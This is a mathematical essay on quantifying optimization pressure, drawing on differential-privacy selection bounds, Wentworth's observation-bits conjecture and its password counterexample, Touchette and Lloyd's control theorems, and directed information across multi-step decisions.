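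This is a standard question in differential privacy, where the same selection acts on results from two neighbouring datasets. For a fixed number of runs K, the K outputs together have a max-divergence of at most Kε from K base outputs, and selecting one can't increase it. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, give an example that reaches Kε exactly, with two possible outputs and a filter that makes the worse one e^ε times as likely. Best-of-K returns the worse output only if all K runs produce it, so its probability grows by a factor of e^(Kε). With ε = 0.1 and K = 10, that probability rises from 0.06 to 0.16 percent.

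Making the number of runs random can remove this multiplication. Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, analyse a procedure that stops after each run with probability γ and returns the best output so far. They prove that if each run is ε-differentially private, the result is 3ε-differentially private, for any average number of runs. An output is returned with probability

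γp / [(γ + (1 − γ)p₀) · (γ + (1 − γ)p₁)],

where p is its probability in one run, p₀ is the probability of a strictly better output, and p₁ = p₀ + p. Each of the three probabilities changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which gives 3ε.

Papernot and Steinke generalise this by drawing the number of runs from a truncated negative binomial distribution with parameter η > −1, which makes the result (2 + η)ε-differentially private. Liu and Talwar's geometric distribution is the case η = 1, and the logarithmic distribution, η = 0, gives 2ε. Liu and Talwar also prove that no reasonably useful selection rule can guarantee much less than 2ε when there are many candidates.

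These constants need bounds in both directions. In the formula above, the cap on p limits how much more likely the filter makes an output, but the caps on p₀ and p₁ limit how much less likely it makes the better outputs. A hard filter can remove those better outputs entirely. Papernot and Steinke therefore require the relation between neighbouring datasets to be symmetric.

With only a one-sided cap, a weaker bound follows from a formula in their proof. If there are no ties, selection from a random number K of runs multiplies the density of an output of rank u by the average of K · u^(K−1). This factor lies between Pr(K = 1) and E[K], so the total is at most

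ε + log(E[K] / Pr(K = 1)).

The table uses searches that average 100 runs and a filter with ε = log 2. Its last column covers the case where that filter removes the highest-scoring half of base outputs, as a safety check might if the score rewarded risky behaviour.

| Number of runs | Average rank of the winner | Limit with two-sided caps, in nats | Total if the filter removes the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
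| Always 100 | 0.990 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Geometric | 0.963 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Logarithmic | 0.847 | 1.4 | 6.5 |

The hard filter's totals are several times the two-sided limits but still far below 69.3. The one-sided formula gives 9.9 nats for the geometric distribution and 7.2 for the logarithmic one, so it isn't very loose here. Randomness doesn't help when divergence is measured from the original base, because the added divergence can be as high as log 100 in every row.

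The average ranks, measured relative to the unfiltered base, show what is lost by choosing the number of runs at random. The logarithmic search makes only one run 15 percent of the time. In a search for the best learning rate on a small image-recognition task, Papernot and Steinke found that a Poisson number of runs gave the best trade-off between accuracy and privacy. They have a Rényi guarantee for that distribution, but no bound that is a fixed multiple of ε.

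A retry loop with a fixed test also avoids the factor K, and Liu and Talwar prove a limit of 2ε for it. Papernot and Steinke write this limit as the sum of the max-divergences in the two directions, so it does not cover a hard filter either. It also does not cover an optimizer that lowers its standard when nothing passes, since Liu and Talwar show that trying R successive thresholds can multiply the divergence by R.

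If the upstream filter is hard and the final test is fixed, the total can be measured exactly as log(1/s), where s is the share of test-passing base outputs that the upstream filter also passes. A filter that passes half of all base outputs shifts the output distribution by 0.69 nats on its own. If the same filter passes only one in 1,000 of the base outputs that pass the test, the selected outputs shift by 6.9 nats.

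## Can observations between stages buy optimization that the sum does not count?

Agents often read a sensor or open a file between steps, then choose an action that suits what they found. We measure selection at each stage in bits, where one bit corresponds to a factor of 2. The sum over stages still counts all of the optimization, provided that each stage's term compares the action with what the base would have done after the same observation. This holds even though a small observation can greatly change what an action achieves. Some plausible shortcuts for computing the sum do fail, though.

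### Wentworth's conjecture and the password

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, conjectured that observing N more bits allows a system at most N more bits of optimization. In his setup, a system receives a random goal G and an independent observation O, and uses both to choose an action A. The outcome Y depends on A and O. The amount of optimization is the largest mutual information I(G;Y) the system can achieve through its choice of actions, where I(G;Y) measures how much one can learn about the goal from the outcome. For example, a system that can reliably produce any of eight outcomes on request has 3 bits of optimization. The conjecture is that letting the system use O adds at most H(O) bits, the entropy of the observation.

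In Wentworth's simplest example, O is a fair coin flip, the system chooses a bit A, and the outcome Y is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two, which is 0 if A and O agree and 1 if they differ. A system that can't see O can't influence Y, which is a fair coin flip whatever the system does. A system that sees O can produce either outcome, so one observed bit gives exactly one bit of optimization.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on suggestions from Yair Halberstadt. A channel can carry a million-bit message, but it is locked with a random 50-bit password. The system sends a message and a guess at the password as its action. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise it is 0. A system that hasn't seen the password guesses right with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so it gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. Observing the 50 bits of the password lets it get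 the full million bits through.

dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, asked what else the system needs to know. The post models the world as one long string of bits with reversible laws, since physics at the smallest scale doesn't destroy information. Locks can exist in such a world too, so a single observed bit can still unlock any amount of optimization. But whoever uses a lock must also know the rules that make it work. Suppose each instruction in those rules compares two bits and may swap two others. In a world of a billion bits, each address takes 30 bits and each instruction 120, so the instructions for moving a million-bit message take 120 million bits.

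Written out in full, the rules take more bits than the optimization they allow. But they are so regular that a loop of about 140 bits can replace them, and dr s doubted that the comparison could become a general theorem. One reader replied that most of the optimization had gone into building the lock, and that whoever turns the key only chooses between the futures the lock leaves open.

### Where the million bits appear

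Suppose that under the base the action and the observation are independent, with distributions P_A and P_O. Selection makes the action depend on the observation but leaves the distribution of O unchanged. The log-ratio of a pair then splits into two parts:

log Q(a, o)/(P(a) · P(o)) = log Q(a)/P(a) + log Q(a, o)/(Q(a) · P(o)).

Averaging over Q gives

D(Q_AO ‖ P_A × P_O) = D(Q_A ‖ P_A) + I(A;O).

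The first term is the cost of favouring some actions over others, and the second is the cost of matching the action to the observation. The outcome depends on A and O by the same rule under Q and P, and processing can't increase a divergence, so

D(Q_Y ‖ P_Y) ≤ D(Q_A ‖ P_A) + I(A;O).

If selection also changes how often each observation occurs, for instance by discarding runs with an awkward password, the right-hand side gains the term D(Q_O ‖ P_O).

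In the XOR example, let the base flip a fair coin for its action, and let the selected system copy O, so that Y is always 0. The selected system's actions are still fair coin flips overall, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. Under the base, Y was 0 half the time, so the outcome's divergence is also 1 bit.

In the password example, suppose the base chooses its message and guess uniformly at random, while the informed system always sends one particular nonzero message. Fixing the message adds 1,000,000 bits of divergence, and matching the guess to the password adds 50. That message comes out with probability 2^(−1,000,050) under the base and with certainty under the informed system. The outcome's divergence is therefore 1,000,050 bits, which equals the sum.

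So the million bits come from choosing the message. A blind system that sends the same message with a randomly guessed password also has an action divergence of a million bits, but the KL divergence of its outcome is only about a billionth of a bit, because the lock nearly always stays shut. Knowing the password lets the choice of message affect the outcome, but the action divergence already includes that selection.

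Wentworth's own measure obeys a similar bound. Applying the inequality to each goal separately, with the average distribution of actions as the base, gives

I(G;Y) ≤ I(A;G) + I(A;O | G).

For the password, the right-hand side is again 1,000,000 + 50, while I(G;Y) is 1,000,000. The other 50 bits account for opening the lock, which happens regardless of the goal and so gives no information about it.

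The sum can undercount optimization if developers record only the actions. In the XOR example, the logged actions look like fair coin flips, as they would under the base, even though the system fully controls the outcome. To find the missing bit, developers would also have to record what the system observed before each action.

### A version of the conjecture that holds

The conjecture is true if optimization means the probability of hitting a target. Suppose the observation has K possible values and the informed system answers value o with action a_o. For any set E of outcomes,

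Q(E) = Σ_o Pr(O = o and a_o leads to E) ≤ Σ_o Pr(a_o leads to E) ≤ K · B(E),

where B(E) is the highest probability with which any blind action leads to E. This is the log K argument for choosing among pipelines, with observations in place of pipelines. An N-bit observation has 2^N values, so it multiplies the chance of success by at most 2^N. It follows that the max-divergence of the outcome from the base exceeds the best blind system's by at most N bits.

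The table compares three measures on the two examples, in bits. The divergences are for a system that aims at one outcome.

| Measure | XOR, blind | XOR, informed | Password, blind | Password, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's I(G;Y) | 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000,000 |
| KL divergence of the outcome | 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000,050 |
| Max-divergence of the outcome | 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 |

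A blind system already raises the probability of its chosen message from 2^(−1,000,050) to 2⁻⁵⁰. Max-divergence counts that increase in full, but KL multiplies it by the 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the message gets through, so almost none of it remains. Wentworth remarked that the password multiplies the optimization by about 2⁵⁰ instead of adding 50 bits to it. Because a logarithm turns a factor of 2⁵⁰ into an addition of 50, the conjecture can hold for probabilities of success while failing for an average number of bits.

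As with choices among pipelines, mutual information can be small even when the probability of a rare event changes greatly. If a system sees the password in only 1 percent of runs and otherwise guesses at random, it opens the lock in about 1 percent of runs, whereas a blind guess would open it about once in 10¹⁵ tries. The mutual information between the system's guess and the password is only 0.42 bits, but the max-information is 43.4 bits.

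### What Touchette and Lloyd proved

In 2000, well before Wentworth's question, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published a theorem that sounds much like his conjecture. It concerns a controller that tries to reduce the uncertainty about a system's state. Let X be the state before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the control action. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

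Here ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction that any blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of information about the state therefore allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond this baseline.

A later paper, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof. Among the runs in which the controller chose action c, it behaves like a blind controller that always applies c, starting from the distribution of X given c. The entropy in those runs therefore falls by at most ΔH_open. Averaging over c gives

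H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_open.

Conditioning can't raise average entropy, so H(X′) is at least H(X′ | C). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X | C) is the mutual information.

Their main example closely resembles the XOR case. The controller can leave a bit alone or flip it, and neither action reduces entropy by itself, so ΔH_open is zero. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the controller measures it without error, one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, the information and the entropy reduction both fall to 0.53 bits.

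The password example doesn't contradict the theorem, partly because the theorem is about entropy, not about reaching a chosen outcome. If the output is 0 until the lock opens, it already has almost no entropy. A system that knows the password can then replace 0 with any chosen message without reducing the entropy.

Suppose instead that the output register starts with a million random bits, which the message overwrites if the guess is right. The informed system removes a million bits of entropy using 50 bits of information. But ΔH_open is also a million bits, because its definition allows any starting distribution, including one in which the password is certain to match the blind controller's fixed guess. The theorem's limit is therefore 1,000,050 bits. If the baseline used the actual starting distribution, in which the password is random, the blind controller would remove about a billionth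 of a bit and the inequality would be false.

*Proof Explained*, a step-by-step guide to the theorem, makes the same point with a harsher environment. The state is a string of five bits. If the action matches it, the state becomes 00000, and otherwise it becomes one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the state is equally likely to be 11111 or 00001. A controller that can tell which it is uses 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. The best blind controller matches half the time and increases the entropy by 2.48 bits. For this starting distribution, one bit of information therefore improves the result by 3.48 bits. The theorem still holds, with equality, because ΔH_open is zero in this environment: a blind controller that starts from a known state can always match it.

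Allowing every starting distribution makes the theorem true but can make it not very informative about a particular task. A version for average scores would be even less informative, because the inequality would hold without any information term. An informed controller's average gain in score can't exceed the gain from the best single pair of state and action, and a blind controller that starts in that state can achieve the same gain.

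The theorem can also show that a controller must have used information. *Proof Explained* describes a milder environment in which a correct guess turns the state into 00000 and a wrong guess leaves it alone, so ΔH_open is 1 bit. A controller that sees four of the five bits lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. An observer who sees only the states can conclude that the controller used at least 1.17 bits of information. It actually used 4, so this lower bound is valid but weak. Testing the controller on strings that end in 1 raises the lower bound to 3 bits.

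### Directed information over several stages

Now let the system make observation O₁, take action A₁, make observation O₂, and so on for T steps. Assume that the base's actions may depend on its earlier actions but not on the observations. The environment produces each new observation from the history by the same rule under Q and P, so those factors cancel in the log-ratio. Splitting the log-ratio of each action as before and averaging gives

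D(Q ‖ P) = D(Q_A₁…A_T ‖ P_A₁…A_T) + Σ_t I(O₁, …, O_t ; A_t | A₁, …, A_(t−1)).

The last sum is the directed information from observations to actions, which James Massey introduced in 1990 to study communication channels with feedback. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) express it as a KL divergence in *Directed Information*. The observations no longer need to keep their original distribution, because earlier actions may affect them.

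Ordinary mutual information would be wrong here because it also counts the influence of actions on observations. Suppose an agent flips a coin for each of 100 actions, and every observation after the first repeats the previous action. The mutual information between actions and observations is 99 bits, but the directed information from observations to actions is zero because the agent never responds to what it sees. Massey's conservation law splits mutual information into the directed information from observations to actions plus the information that flows from past actions to later observations, which accounts for all 99 bits here.

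Directed information counts only what each action newly reveals about the observations. If an agent reads a password once and types it at two locks, the directed information is 50 bits, since the second guess reveals nothing new about the password. The total divergence is still 100 bits if the base guesses independently each time. The other 50 bits appear in the first term, because two identical guesses would be very unlikely under the base.

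*Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (2009) describes directed information as what side information can reveal when it arrives step by step. Tsur and colleagues report that if a gambler gets a tip before each horse race, the tips raise the best possible growth rate of the gambler's wealth by exactly the directed information per race, so one bit is worth one extra doubling of that wealth.

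Real base processes often respond to observations too. If the base is a careful driver who already brakes at red lights, directed information would still count a new driver's braking at red lights as optimization. In such cases one should return to the chain rule and compare each action with the base's response to the same history, so that a driver who behaves exactly like the base has zero divergence.

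The limit on hitting a target also extends to several stages. If the observation at step t has K_t possible values, there are at most K₁ · K₂ · … · K_T possible sequences of observations, and each leads to one sequence of actions. A blind system could commit to any of these action sequences in advance. The informed system's chance of success is therefore at most that product times the best blind system's. Ten yes-or-no observations can multiply the chance of success by at most 1,024, even if each observation depends on earlier actions.

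### Entropy under repeated control

Touchette and Lloyd also state their theorem for successive steps, with every entropy and the information term conditioned on past control actions. Cao and Feito (2008), in *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems*, compute the total entropy reduction that comes from the controller's information:

Σ_k I(C_k ; X_k | C₁, …, C_(k−1)).

Repeated measurements of the same fact therefore don't count twice. If the state and the past actions fully determine each new action, the total is the entropy of the record of actions, however many measurements the controller made. Errors in choosing between two actions reduce the total, by 0.47 bits per step at an error rate of 10 percent.

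Many controllers have to hold a system in place against noise. In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) prove that such a controller must acquire information at least as fast as the system's entropy would grow if control stopped. They measure information by the transfer entropy rate, which is closely related to directed information. Suppose a bit flips at random once per second on average. Keeping it at 0 for 70 percent of the time takes at least 0.49 bits per second, and keeping it there for 99 percent of the time takes at least 6.5 bits per second.

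The controller that needs the least information sometimes flips the bit when it is already correct. For the 70 percent target, it flips the bit at a rate of 0.43 times per second while the bit is at 0. Never making this mistake would require matching actions to states more closely, which takes more information.

Leighton and colleagues use the actual controlled distribution as their starting point. That choice would make Touchette and Lloyd's inequality false in general, but it works here because their control actions only shift the state. A known shift moves every state without merging any, so it can't reduce entropy by itself. Typing a password into the lock, by contrast, can merge 2^1,000,000 register contents into one.
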